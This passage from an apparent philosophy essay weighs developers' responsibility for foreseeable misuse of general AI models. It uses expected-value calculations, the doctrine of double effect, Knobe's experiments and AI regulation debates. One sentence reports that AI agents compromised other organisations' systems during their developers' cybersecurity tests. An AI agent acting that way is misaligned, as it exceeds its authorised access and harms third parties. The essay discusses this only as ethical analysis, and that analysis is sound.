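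The discount does not apply to the managers who hoped for poisonings, so their total stays at −50. With a weight of one-half, the original laboratory may therefore release a model that these managers may not, although the same numbers of people are expected to live and die in both cases. As Douglas notes, the expected value now depends on who is deciding. Quinn's view fits this fairly well, but anyone who uses it in this calculation has to choose a numerical weight.

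The verdict changes when the weight given to foreseen deaths equals the expected number of lives saved divided by the expected number of deaths. If the model is expected to save more lives than the deaths it causes, the laboratory may release it even when those deaths count in full, so its good intentions make no difference. If the expected deaths are ten times the expected lives saved, the laboratory may release it only at a weight below one-tenth. At a weight of one-half, the discount changes the verdict only when the expected deaths are between one and two times the expected lives saved.

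In the laboratory's case, the discount changes the verdict only if the probability of poisoning is between about 3.3 and 6.7 per cent. Release is acceptable below that range even without the discount, and unacceptable above it even with the discount. If a laboratory can't tell whether the probability is 2 per cent or 10 per cent, that uncertainty is a bigger problem than how much its intentions count.

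Precautions can also matter more than the discount. Suppose a filter reduces the probability of a poisoning from 5 to 1 per cent but blocks some legitimate research, so that the treatment would save 180 lives instead of 200. Release with the filter is worth 90 − 30*w*, or 60 if every death has full weight. This is better than release without the filter unless *w* is below one-twelfth. Good intentions could therefore excuse a laboratory for leaving the filter out only if merely foreseen deaths counted for almost nothing.

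The discount also helps the laboratory only if it applies to harms alone. If the managers wanted only revenue, they merely foresaw the treatment too. If we discounted foreseen benefits in the same way, as Duff's remark about the factory owner might suggest, the expected value would be *w* × (100 − 150), which is negative for any weight above zero. Defenders of double effect don't usually discount benefits like this, but they need to explain why a merely foreseen death should count for less when a merely foreseen rescue does not.

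### Who should make the estimates

A real laboratory would have to estimate the figures in these calculations. Douglas acknowledges that there may be little evidence for the probabilities and no satisfactory common scale for the outcomes. Counting quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by health, would capture illness as well as death, but not harms such as the privacy people lose to new security measures after an attack. He suggests treating the result as an imperfect guide.

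Some errors are also likely to favour release. Douglas cites evidence that people make self-serving estimates and underestimate harms that affect large numbers. A laboratory that needs the revenue might make both mistakes when it considers the risk of a mass poisoning. Douglas suggests leaving the calculation to a committee or regulator while scientists follow simpler rules. Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, also argue that scientists are prone to misjudge the risks and benefits of their own work and should share responsibility with people who can assess it more completely and with less bias.

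*The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict good outcomes but cannot predict harm. A laboratory that tells investors how likely its model is to produce a new medicine should also be prepared to estimate the chance that the model will help a poisoner.

Douglas leaves open which outcomes belong on the list. The agent might list every possible outcome, only the most likely ones, or all the reasonably foreseeable ones. With a general model, the list of reasonably foreseeable outcomes could be almost as long as the list of possible ones.

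### If almost every use is foreseeable

People can ask a general model about nearly anything, so its developer can foresee that they will use it for poisoning, fraud, stalking and cheating at school. If developers are responsible for all foreseeable uses, every developer of a general model seems to be responsible for every kind of misuse, and foreseeability doesn't distinguish between them. Trusilo and Danks come close to inviting this objection when they suggest calling AI "omni-use". They also mention the comparison with a hammer manufacturer, whom we don't hold responsible when a buyer uses the hammer to hurt someone.

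*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) makes almost the opposite point. The maker of a narrow tool, such as a system for medical diagnosis, can anticipate its harms fairly well, but the maker of a general-purpose system is less able to foresee specific harms. Both points can be true. The laboratory can foresee that somebody will ask its model for help with a poisoning, so it can build a filter for such requests. It can't warn the victim, because it can't foresee who will ask or whom they want to kill.

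*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes a similar view of malfunctions. It objects to framing the results as "unintended harms" because, once people know how general-purpose AI tends to go wrong, its developers can foresee those failures even if ordinary users can't. Misuse is a different problem, but a developer who knows how people try to misuse its models is in much the same position.

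One reply to the objection is to require more than a bare possibility of harm. Forge's definition of dual use refers to a "sufficiently high" risk, and *Taking due care* (2008) describes life scientists' obligations as preventing "foreseeable and highly probable harm". Such thresholds exclude many remote possibilities, but they may exclude too much. Few people would call the laboratory's 5 per cent chance of a mass poisoning highly probable, yet that chance was enough to make release the worse choice. The probability also depends on whether we estimate it for a single user or for all users together, as with the invented 50 million.

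So we also have to consider how bad the harm would be. *Dual-use decision making* quotes Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid's proposal to measure the danger of a research programme by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. By this measure, a small chance of a mass poisoning is much more dangerous than a near-certainty of unkind poems.

A US government advisory board combined several such limits in its definition of "dual-use research of concern". *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* reports that the board reserved the label for life sciences work that people can reasonably expect to yield something open to direct misapplication, where the misapplication would pose a significant threat with broad consequences. The same limits could help with AI models. A model that guides someone through the hard part of making a poison contributes much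 more directly to harm than one that teaches him to read, even though reading may eventually help him study poisons. These limits still leave some guesswork because, as the same source says, it is hard to know how someone will misuse knowledge without unusual insight into his plans.

The laboratory can also do more to prevent misuse than the hammer manufacturer, which has no practical way to control a hammer after selling it. A laboratory that runs its model on its own computers can refuse requests as they arrive or close an account. It loses much of this control if it publishes the model for anyone to download, but it can also foresee that loss before publishing. *Taking due care* uses criteria for preventable harm to decide which duties are reasonable. It concludes that preventing bioterrorism is beyond life scientists' responsibility, but that they can reasonably be expected to consider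 how others might misuse their work, protect access to sensitive material and report activities that worry them.

Even with these replies, the objection is partly right. Foreseeability can establish that a developer has to answer for a kind of harm, but how much the developer should have done about it depends on how probable and severe the harm was and how easily the developer could have prevented it. The requirement to answer for foreseeable harm can apply to everyone who makes a general model without being absurd. Every driver has to watch for pedestrians, and that duty is reasonable even though it doesn't single out any particular driver.

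### Who can notice a risk and act on it

In the May 2026 essay *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Bryn Williams-Jones, a bioethicist at the Université de Montréal, argues that research ethics pays too much attention to what researchers intend. Williams-Jones points out that data and technologies move between settings and that people repurpose them in ways that are hard to predict. For example, public health agencies used digital contact tracing to fight COVID-19, but the tools also raised fears of long-term surveillance. We would learn little about who should have protected the data later by asking what the tools' designers wanted.

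Williams-Jones would rather ask who can notice a risk, and what they are able and willing to do about it. Researchers can consider risks when they design a study or decide whether to share their data. Funders influence which projects go ahead, and governments regulate particular uses, often after a technology has begun to spread. Responsibility is therefore shared, but he denies that this diminishes it. He wants stronger oversight where the risks are greater, and he objects to using "dual use" as an accusation against researchers or as an excuse for broad restrictions that nobody has analysed carefully.

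The essay doesn't say how to divide responsibility between these people when something goes wrong. Its claim that nobody has full control also fits a university researcher better than the laboratory. A researcher who publishes a paper usually has little control over what readers do with it. The laboratory may choose the training texts, test the finished model, decide who can use it and see what they ask, so at several stages it is best placed to notice that someone is looking for help with a poisoning.

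## The view that intention bears on blame but not on permission

The laboratory's managers have to decide whether to release the model before anyone can blame them for it. A defender of double effect thinks the managers' aims can affect that decision, because they affect whether release is permissible. Some philosophers accept that aiming at a death differs from foreseeing it, but think the difference matters only to people judging the managers.

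### The pilot who asks for advice

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The pilot asks us whether he may do it. According to double effect, he may if he intends to destroy the factory and merely foresees the children's deaths, but not if he intends to kill the children to terrorize the enemy. Thomson finds it absurd that he should decide "by looking inward". She thinks he needs facts about the town and the war, such as how much the factory matters and how many children are in the hospital.

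Her other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may give it to her, because she needs it to live, though he will be gravely at fault for giving it in order to kill her. Someone can also do wrong without being at fault. She concludes that whether a person would be at fault for doing something is irrelevant to whether he may do it. A bad intention matters morally only because it puts him at fault, so it is irrelevant to permission too.

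The view that intention bears on blame but not on permission is an objection to double effect as a rule about what people may do. Thomson allows in a footnote that someone could treat double effect as a claim about fault instead, and thinks some of Anscombe's remarks could be read that way.

### A board with mixed motives

Thomson's objection, which she made about self-defence and war, also applies to a company's board. Suppose the directors ask their head of safety whether they may release a model that is good at chemistry. She can tell them how much misuse to expect, what the filters would stop and what students would lose if the company withheld the model. It would be strange for her to say that she must first know whether any director hopes someone will use the model to poison people.

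The directors may also vote for the same release for different reasons. Suppose three want to help drug researchers, a fourth wants revenue, and a fifth hopes for a few poisonings. If the fifth director's hopes make the release impermissible, the company could apparently make it permissible by replacing him, although the same number of people would probably die. Thomson makes a similar point about a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal dose of painkiller and is glad to be rid of him. If the patient may have the drug, he should not have to wait for a doctor with better motives.

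A defender of double effect could answer that a company's intentions lie in its plans, which the head of safety can read. If the plan is to leave out a filter so that enough attacks succeed, she has an excellent reason to object. But she would be objecting to the missing filter, and she could object just as well if the company had left it out to save money.

### Why a bad aim can look like the reason an act is wrong

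T. M. Scanlon agrees with Thomson about permission and tries to explain why people are tempted to disagree. In his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (Dancy wrote the other half), he distinguishes between using a moral principle to decide what to do and using it to assess how someone decided. Suppose I break a promise to make money. Looking back, you might say that I was wrong to treat my own profit as a good enough reason. But if I had asked you beforehand why I shouldn't break it, you would have told me that I had promised, rather than that I would be acting for profit.

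Scanlon treats the two bombers in the same way. War permits deadly force against a military objective, as long as the attackers take adequate precautions and the civilian deaths are proportionate to the objective's importance. A munitions factory is a military objective, but civilians are not, even if killing them would shorten the war. The terror raid therefore has no justification, whatever the pilot intends. A raid that destroys the factory and also terrifies the population is permissible only if it would have been permissible as a raid on the factory alone.

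In the laboratory case, this means that nobody may count the poisonings as a benefit. The managers who hoped for them cannot justify release by citing the licensing rules that the deaths would produce, but they can cite the help that the model gives to students and drug researchers. If that help would justify the original laboratory's release, it also justifies theirs, provided that they take the same precautions. If it wouldn't, the original laboratory's decent motives cannot justify its release either. This view therefore rules out a discount on merely foreseen deaths like the one added to Douglas's calculation.

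Scanlon developed the view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he accepts that intentions sometimes affect permission indirectly. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains how. One way is that intentions help predict what people will do. Managers who want poisonings are likely to look for safeguards to loosen, so a regulator has good reason to care what they want. Intentions also matter when other people rely on them. Scanlon's example is a man who pretends to care about a rich relative's health so that she will leave him money. Similarly, chemists might write training exercises for a laboratory only because they believe it is looking for antidotes. If the laboratory is actually seeking something they would never help with, it wrongs them by exploiting their mistake.

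Beyond these cases, Scanlon thinks that an agent's reasons affect the *meaning* of an act, the significance, for him and for others, of his willingness to do it for those reasons. To blame someone, on this account, is to judge that his reasons reveal attitudes that impair his relations with other people, and to change one's own attitude to him accordingly. Blame need not involve punishment or anger. Lillehammer describes a Mafioso who pays for his dinner only because he feels like showing off. He acts permissibly, because he owes the restaurant owner the money, but he shows the owner no respect.

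### Two laboratories, one model

Suppose two laboratories release identical models with identical safeguards and have the same evidence about the likely effects. Both expect some poisonings, which the first laboratory regrets and the second hopes for. On Scanlon's view, releasing the model is permissible for both or for neither. A regulator who discovers the second laboratory's hope still has reason to blame it, for example by no longer taking its word about anything. If the second laboratory then weakens a filter to make poisonings more likely, its conduct differs from the first's and may be impermissible even if the first's is not.

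A developer that did not aim at the harm may still deserve nearly as much blame as one that did. Scanlon cites Bennett, who doubts that the distinction between means and side effects matters even to how we judge a person. We think badly of the doctor who relishes her patient's death because she wants him dead as an end. Unlike her, the managers who hoped for poisonings did not want the deaths as an end, but were willing to accept them for a market without rivals, much as the indifferent managers were willing to accept them for revenue.

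Thomson denies that using someone is in general worse than ignoring him. You are working on an underground railway line when a train comes towards you. In one version, the only way to save yourself is to shove another workman into its path to stop it. In another, the only way is to force yourself into a small alcove where he is standing, which will crush him. You use him only in the first version, but Thomson thinks the act is equally bad in both. She thinks that killing a bystander you have no use for, as if he were not there, shows no less disrespect than using him. If that is right, Quinn's complaint about using people is weaker than it looks, and managers who ignore the expected poisonings may deserve as much blame as managers who rely on them.

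### What defenders of double effect reply

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), McMahan denies that double effect tells people to inspect their own motives. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually settles on an intention only after working out what she may do. The terror bomber already has an intention, and may want to know whether he is permitted to drop the bombs for the reason he has. Thomson agrees that this reason cannot justify killing children, and McMahan sees nothing odd in telling the bomber that he therefore may not act on it. McMahan adds that most people throughout history have thought that a wrongful intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

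Alfred's case looks harder, because it seems absurd to forbid him to give his wife the cure. McMahan answers that Alfred's options include giving it to her with an acceptable intention, and that Alfred can't make a bad option permissible by refusing to consider a better one. Alfred's belief that the bottle contains poison complicates this answer, since he can hardly give her what he thinks is poison in order to cure her. But a loving husband who made the same mistake would raise the same problem. Philosophers commonly distinguish between what is permissible given the facts, given the available evidence and given what the agent believes, and McMahan thinks there is no single answer to whether Alfred may give his wife what is in the bottle.

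Scanlon also argues that permission concerns only what we can choose, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. McMahan tests this with a man who could save a stranger by making a trivial sacrifice. The man would gain nothing by it, so her need is his only reason to save her, but he does not see it as a reason. He therefore seems unable to choose to save her. Scanlon's argument would then imply that he may let her die, which McMahan finds unacceptable. McMahan thinks people can decide, after enough deliberation, which reasons are acceptable and act on those. A director who hopes for poisonings could likewise ask himself whether that is an acceptable reason to vote for a release.

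Frances Kamm, another critic of double effect, holds that the terror bomber's victims have no right that he act for a good reason, because they can point to nothing affecting them that counts against the bombing. McMahan thinks this argument would also threaten the distinction between killing and letting die. Suppose a murderer is about to kill a man, and you could stop her only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. That injury is serious enough to excuse you from saving him. You then realise that she may damage his organs, which could save several other people, so you kill him yourself in a way that preserves them. He would have died at about the same time anyway, but he still seems to have had a right that you not kill him. McMahan argues that if the difference between killing someone and letting him die can matter when the victim is no worse off, the killer's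 intention might matter too. A laboratory that hopes to defend itself by saying that the poisoner did the killing should also be wary of Kamm's argument, because its defence relies on a similar distinction.

Critics must also explain why terror bombing is wrong. Thomson suggests that it may be wrong because it is mostly, or always, unnecessary, but McMahan points out that it would then be permissible whenever it worked better than attacking factories. He objects to Scanlon's answer on the ground that a military advantage has no value in itself. Destroying a factory justifies civilian deaths only because it helps to win a just war, and terror might help to win the same war. Scanlon therefore has to explain why destroying a factory can justify civilian deaths if spreading terror can't.

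Lillehammer offers a different kind of counterexample, in which I tell your friends, in front of you, that judges threw you out of the first round of a talent competition. The story is true, but I tell it only to humiliate you. My intention is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and Lillehammer thinks that describing it that way is enough to explain why it is wrong. This is a good objection to the claim that intentions never make an act wrong in themselves. It is less effective against the example of the two laboratories, because releasing a model does not require any particular attitude towards the people it may harm.

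Some defenders change the doctrine. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson's objection misunderstands the role of intention in double effect, and reformulates the doctrine by distinguishing a type of act from a particular instance of it. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, considers possible intentions as well as actual ones. If an act is permissible whenever someone could do it with an acceptable intention, Alfred may give his wife the cure. But then the managers who hoped for poisonings may also release their model whenever the original laboratory could, so a defender who accepts this condition can no longer claim that the two laboratories differ in what they may do.

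For outsiders, the disagreement may have little practical effect. McMahan describes a commander who must choose between two pilots for a justified raid on a military facility next to a hospital. One pilot has good intentions but will probably be shot down or miss, while the other is highly skilled but wants to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks it would be impermissible for the skilled pilot to fly the mission but permissible for the commander to send him. A regulator choosing between a well-meaning laboratory with poor security and a cynical one with excellent security faces a similar choice, except that the cynical laboratory's motives may eventually affect its security.

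McMahan thought in 2009 that critics had probably reduced double effect to a minority position among moral philosophers. This was an informed impression, based partly on his experience as an editor of the journal *Ethics*, where some younger authors dismissed the doctrine in a footnote. Cavanaugh has since defended the doctrine, in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* (2014), against the charge that it confuses judging acts with judging agents. Wołk, in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2025), thinks Scanlon's framework is a workable alternative, though Scanlon may overlook the doctrine's practical usefulness in some dilemmas.

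### The chairman who did not care

Both sides appeal to ordinary intuitions, some of which psychologists and philosophers have tested. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) presented 78 people in a Manhattan park with a story about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help". Of those who read the "harm" version, 82 per cent said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23 per cent of those who read the "help" version said that he intentionally helped it.

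Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill and sends a squad to the top of it. In one version, this moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and some die. In the other, it moves them out of the line of fire and saves them. Of those who read the first version, 77 per cent said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while 30 per cent of those who read the second said he intentionally took them out of it.

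Knobe also asked participants how much blame or praise each man deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, the average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. Duff's remark that people get no credit for good effects they merely foresaw seems to match ordinary opinion fairly well. The chairman closely resembles the indifferent managers, but Knobe's participants were judging an environmental programme and a battle, not the release of an AI model.

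The main result has held up well. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project. According to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, they found a standardised difference between the groups of 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. One exception is *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a Persian-language replication that did not find the effect in an Iranian sample with varied scenarios.

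People might call the harm intentional only because saying otherwise would seem to excuse the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, tested this by asking 67 people to rank four statements about him. One said that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and another said that he did not harm it intentionally but was still to blame. Participants could therefore blame him without calling the harm intentional, yet 52 per cent ranked the first statement top and 21 per cent the second. McGuire (2014) argues, on different grounds, that the effect may show only how people use these words when they respond to hypothetical stories.

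Knobe's chairman says he does not care about the damage, so his case does not show how people would judge a chairman who regretted it. *Inferences about character and motive influence intentionality attributions about side effects* reports two studies that provide the nearest evidence. Participants who read a favourable description of someone's character judged his good side effects more intentional than his bad ones, which reverses Knobe's pattern. They also rated a side effect as more intentional when it fitted the person's character and motives. This suggests that visible regret would make people less inclined to call the harm intentional, but having a good character is different from regretting a particular decision.

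Knobe's finding is awkward for double effect because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if people classify a harm as intended partly because they already think it wrong, its being intended cannot explain why it is wrong. Someone who thinks a laboratory was reckless may say that it intended the poisonings, while an admirer calls them a side effect, even though they agree about what the laboratory planned and expected. Bratman's and Duff's tests give some protection against this because they depend on what the laboratory had to work out and whether its plan would have failed without the deaths. The encyclopedia also reports Richard Holton's less troubling explanation, that a person violates a norm just by knowingly doing what it forbids but complies with one only by intending to comply. People might therefore apply "intentionally" differently to good and bad effects without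 any bias.

The experiments cannot settle whether Thomson and Scanlon are right. Participants who called the harm intentional may have meant it only in something like Sidgwick's wide sense, and double effect depends on a narrower one. Knobe compared a foreseen harm with a foreseen benefit, whereas double effect compares a foreseen harm with the same harm as an aim. Testing that would require a chairman who wanted to damage the environment. Knobe also asked participants about intention, blame and praise, but not whether the chairman was permitted to start the programme. Even if he had asked, a majority could be mistaken about what is permissible. The blame scores do show that people can condemn someone severely for a harm he never aimed at, when he says he doesn't care about it.

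## When another person does the harm

Knobe's chairman and the two pilots cause harm themselves, but the laboratory's model leads to harm only if a user chooses to poison someone. This makes it unclear whether double effect applies to the laboratory's case and whether the user's choice relieves the managers of responsibility.

### Does the doctrine fit dual use?

In *Double Effect and Dual Use*, Briggle (2005) thinks the doctrine of double effect helps to clarify the problem of dual use. He reduces the doctrine to two conditions, that the agent does not intend the harm and has a proportionate reason for causing it. On this view, dual use covers any activity, object or body of knowledge that someone intends for good but that has foreseeable bad consequences.

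Briggle finds the condition about intention fairly easy to apply, at least in theory. If someone is trying to engineer an especially virulent pathogen to do harm, others should obviously stop him. The difficult cases involve researchers who want vaccines and cures. These cases raise the question of proportion, which a complete ban on dangerous knowledge would not resolve. Briggle quotes the philosopher Stanley Rosen, who argued that the only secure protection against science would be to abolish it. Even then, we would have to destroy all the children too, because any of them might grow up to rediscover what we had abolished. Briggle concludes that double effect offers some conceptual clarity, but that risk assessment and scenario building are better guides to policy.

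Briggle applies the same conditions to examples of two different kinds of harm. In 1991 the US military destroyed Iraqi power facilities that served both soldiers and civilians, and so itself cut off the civilians' electricity. A biologist who publishes a technique harms nobody unless someone else turns it into a weapon. Briggle doesn't discuss whether that other person's choice changes anything.

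Uniacke, in her chapter for Rappert and Selgelid, argues that dual-use dilemmas are not typical cases of double effect. She lists Briggle among the writers who assume that they are cases of it. In a typical case, the agent foresees the harm as certain or highly probable. The harm is usually unavoidable, and it follows directly from the act that does the good. A researcher who worries about misuse often can't tell how probable it is, and any harm would come indirectly, through another person's choice.

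The first of these differences is smaller for a developer with very many users. On the invented figures used earlier, a laboratory with 50 million users could be 99 per cent sure that at least one of them would poison someone. But the harm would still be indirect and would still depend on the poisoner.

### The pedestrian, the hostage and the bartender

Uniacke sees no reason in principle why double effect could not apply to harm that another person causes. She considers three cases. In the first, her driver with failed brakes hits the pedestrian only because someone else jostles the pedestrian into the car's path. In the second, the Gestapo threatens to torture or kill an innocent hostage unless Uniacke reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. She refuses, foreseeing that they will carry out the threat. In the third, she takes a job as a bartender. However careful she is, she will almost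 certainly someday serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill somebody.

The hostage case is the least like the laboratory's, because Uniacke, by staying silent, gives the Gestapo nothing that they use against the hostage. The driver and the bartender do contribute something, since the jostler needs a moving car and the drunk driver needs a drink. Uniacke calls this enabling or aiding. Such a contribution also separates the laboratory from the woman who refuses Anscombe's tyrant, since releasing a model gives the poisoner something he can use.

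Uniacke thinks the bartender is probably the closest match. The bartender acts rather than refusing to act, and the harm is indirect. The bartender also takes up a long-term activity, much as a developer does when it offers a model to the public.

The match is imperfect, though. The drunk driver's judgment is poor because of what the bartender sold him, while the poisoner may be sober. The jostler may act deliberately, but the driver's own car causes the death. In none of the three cases does someone only supply the means to a person who then chooses, with a clear head, to kill. Duff's gunsmith does this, but he knows what his customer is planning. Uniacke's conclusion about dual use therefore depends more on the principle she draws from the examples than on any one of them.

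### Foresight and means

According to that principle, a person is accountable for another's harmful act if she meets two conditions at the time of her own act:

1. She can reasonably foresee that the other person will bring about the harm.
2. By acting as she does, she gives someone the means or the opportunity to bring it about.

Meeting both conditions is enough to make someone accountable. Uniacke writes "if" and not "only if" because some people would also hold the agent in the hostage case accountable for what the Gestapo does. Someone who meets both conditions is also culpable to some degree if she has no justification or excuse. The laboratory in the invented case meets both, since it expects some poisonings and supplies the help.

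A chemistry teacher also gives students something that a poisoner could use. Suppose she teaches 4,000 students, and each has the same one in ten million chance of using what she taught to poison someone. The chance that any of them does so is about one in 2,500. She can foresee that a student *might* become a poisoner, but hardly that one *will*, whereas the laboratory can foresee that somebody will because its single decision to release the model covers all 50 million users. The laboratory is also deciding about far more expected deaths than the teacher is, and can spread the cost of a precaution over far more people. That is a reason to treat the two differently, even though each user is no more dangerous than each student.

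Uniacke draws two duties from her principle. One is a strong, though not absolute, duty not to give other people the means of doing harm. The other is a duty to try to prevent harm that one has enabled, which she thinks is stronger than anyone's general duty to prevent wrongdoing. If the laboratory's staff happen to learn that a customer of another company is planning a poisoning, they should tell the police, but nobody would expect them to have been searching for such people. If the customer is using the laboratory's own model, it is reasonable to ask whether the staff were searching and how much they had spent on the search.

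Neither condition depends on what the person is aiming at. Uniacke herself asks at one point whether we need double effect to reach these conclusions, and we don't seem to. Trusilo and Danks reached a similar view of military uses through foreseeability alone. If the managers who hoped for poisonings are in a worse position than the original laboratory, double effect still explains why.

### What the user gets, and who is hurt

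Enabling ranges from selling a finished weapon to answering a question. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, proposes classifying misuse by who the misuser is, who might be harmed, and whether the risk is direct ("first-order") or indirect ("higher-order"). Gene editing carries a first-order risk because someone could use it directly to make a harmful organism. Large language models carry both kinds of risk. Their higher-order risks arise because they can pass on the knowledge needed to build a dangerous technology, or help someone program another AI system that the person then misuses.

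A swindler who has the model write his letters is misusing it directly. A poisoner gets only knowledge from the model, and must still obtain materials and make the poison somewhere the model's developer can't see. The developer might therefore observe most of the fraud but only the beginning of the poisoning.

Higher-order risks are also harder to foresee. Hähnel points out that nobody knows in detail which technologies people could build with a language model's help. The laboratory can foresee that someone will ask about known poisons, but it can't prepare in the same way for a weapon nobody has thought of. Uniacke's first condition is therefore easier to meet for familiar dangers than for new ones.

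Who misuses the model matters because the developer may have a relationship with them. Hähnel worries about well-meaning researchers becoming bound to malevolent outsiders, as when an institution pressures its scientists into serving its bad purposes. He thinks liability should depend on how much someone took part in the exchange and how predictable the damage was. A laboratory that negotiates a contract with a brutal government would then be more liable than one whose model an anonymous stranger misuses, even if both foresaw the same amount of harm.

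Hähnel accepts many of Uniacke's contrasts between dual use and double effect, and adds that dual use more often involves the intentions of groups than of individuals. He still thinks the doctrine of double effect is worth keeping, because without some account of action we would overlook what the people who want a technology intend to do with it.

### The case for blaming only the misuser

Some people would reject Uniacke's principle because the poisoner, unlike a failed brake, knows what he is doing and could stop at any time. On this view, his free, informed and malicious choice breaks the causal chain between the model and the death. He answers for the death, and the laboratory's earlier contribution is merely part of the background.

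This view has much in its favor. It holds people responsible for their own actions, so a poisoner can't excuse himself by saying that someone should have stopped him. It also protects anyone who supplies useful things to strangers. If a librarian had to answer for what readers did with chemistry books, she might reasonably refuse to lend them, and honest readers would lose the most.

In AI policy, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued for a similar division of responsibility. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* uses the hammer comparison, pointing out that lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime for how to make hammers. Perault and McCune argued in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a September 2025 podcast episode, that AI rules should regulate harmful use and not model development. The firm's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* adds that people who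 commit fraud with AI are liable under existing law.

a16z invests in start-ups that would have to comply with rules on development, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its arguments don't depend on that interest. Speakers in its *How Should AI Be Regulated?* argue that such rules are hard to define, easy to get around and likely to become obsolete. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that because people can put a general model to so many uses, the features those uses share tend to be technical, such as the model's size and the computing power it needs. These are often poor proxies for the harms that worry regulators. For example, a rule based on size could burden a large model that only helps students and miss a small one that helps poisoners.

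Many countries also have a practical reason to focus on how models are used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that such jurisdictions must govern models built by foreign companies they can neither license nor tax. The European Union has nevertheless imposed obligations on general-purpose models themselves, with further obligations for those that carry systemic risk.

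### Where the chain does not break

If every free and malicious choice broke the chain, even Duff's gunsmith would not be responsible for the harm, and few people would accept that. A defender of this view could reply that the choice breaks the chain only when the supplier doesn't know about it in advance. But then the supplier's responsibility depends on his knowledge, which is close to Uniacke's first condition, and the disagreement is about how much he has to know.

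The argument also seems to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that any share given to the laboratory reduces the poisoner's. But we don't normally shorten a murderer's sentence because a guard was asleep. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests separating the ways we hold people to account. After an autonomous weapon commits a wrong, the company that designed it might have to compensate the victims, while the commander who deployed it might suffer damage to his career. Similarly, we could send the poisoner to prison and still ask the laboratory's managers why they left out the filter. Happe, Cito and Wachter's *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* singles out the user without clearing everyone else. It compares him to someone who delegates a task to an agent and remains responsible for the agent's foreseeable actions.

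Sometimes an AI system causes harm without anyone misusing it. The same paper reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic compromised other organisations' systems during the companies' own cybersecurity tests. In those cases, no one's malicious choice of target broke the chain of causation between the companies and the harm.

Punishing a misuser doesn't help the person he has killed, and the threat of punishment may not deter someone who expects to die in his own attack. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that rules on use have a place, but argues that developers of the most advanced models have a lasting role in mitigating major harms, including harms to people who are neither users nor developers. Rules on deployment can also leave gaps. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act doesn't require organisations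 that deploy AI systems to anticipate new malicious uses of autonomous agents.

The firm's own proposals don't treat AI models entirely like hammers. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also suggests that a government office could test models for abilities relevant to chemical, biological and other attacks. It also calls for companies to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. The roadmap claims that AI creates no new risk overall in cyberattacks, because it helps defenders as well as attackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* instead expects attackers to gain more in the short term. It cites research on one method of attack, planting flaws through malicious bug reports or fixes, that found attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending.

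The view is a much better guide to who should be punished than to who should take precautions. The poisoner deserves the heaviest blame, and criminal law is mostly concerned with him. But it doesn't follow that the managers may ignore him when they decide what to release.

### If we don't, somebody else will

A developer might admit that it enables misuse but deny that this makes any difference, because another developer would have supplied the same skill and the poisoner would have killed his victim anyway.

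The expected-value example shows what this defence can achieve. Releasing the laboratory's model was expected to save 100 lives and cost 150, for a net loss of 50. Now suppose there is a probability *q* that a rival will release an equivalent model whatever the laboratory does, and that a second such model would add neither benefit nor danger. Withholding the model then has an expected value of −50*q*, so the difference that release makes is

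−50 − (−50*q*) = −50(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.9, the expected loss from release is 5 lives instead of 50. Some expected loss remains unless the rival is certain to release. The rival would supply the treatment as well as the poison, so a laboratory that discounts the harm because of the rival must discount the benefit too.

The verdict changes if the rival is more likely to provide the harmful help than the beneficial help. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the poisoner could get the same help elsewhere but only a 50 per cent chance that drug researchers could. Releasing the model would then add 50 expected lives saved and only 15 expected deaths. This is a respectable argument for release, but the laboratory needs evidence about what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work.

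It also matters whether the skill is already available elsewhere or only likely to be. *Uplift* is how much better a person can do a task with a model than with the other tools he could use. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, the laboratory's model may give the poisoner no uplift. If a rival only plans to release such a model next year, the poisoner can't use it yet, so the laboratory's model may still give him uplift.

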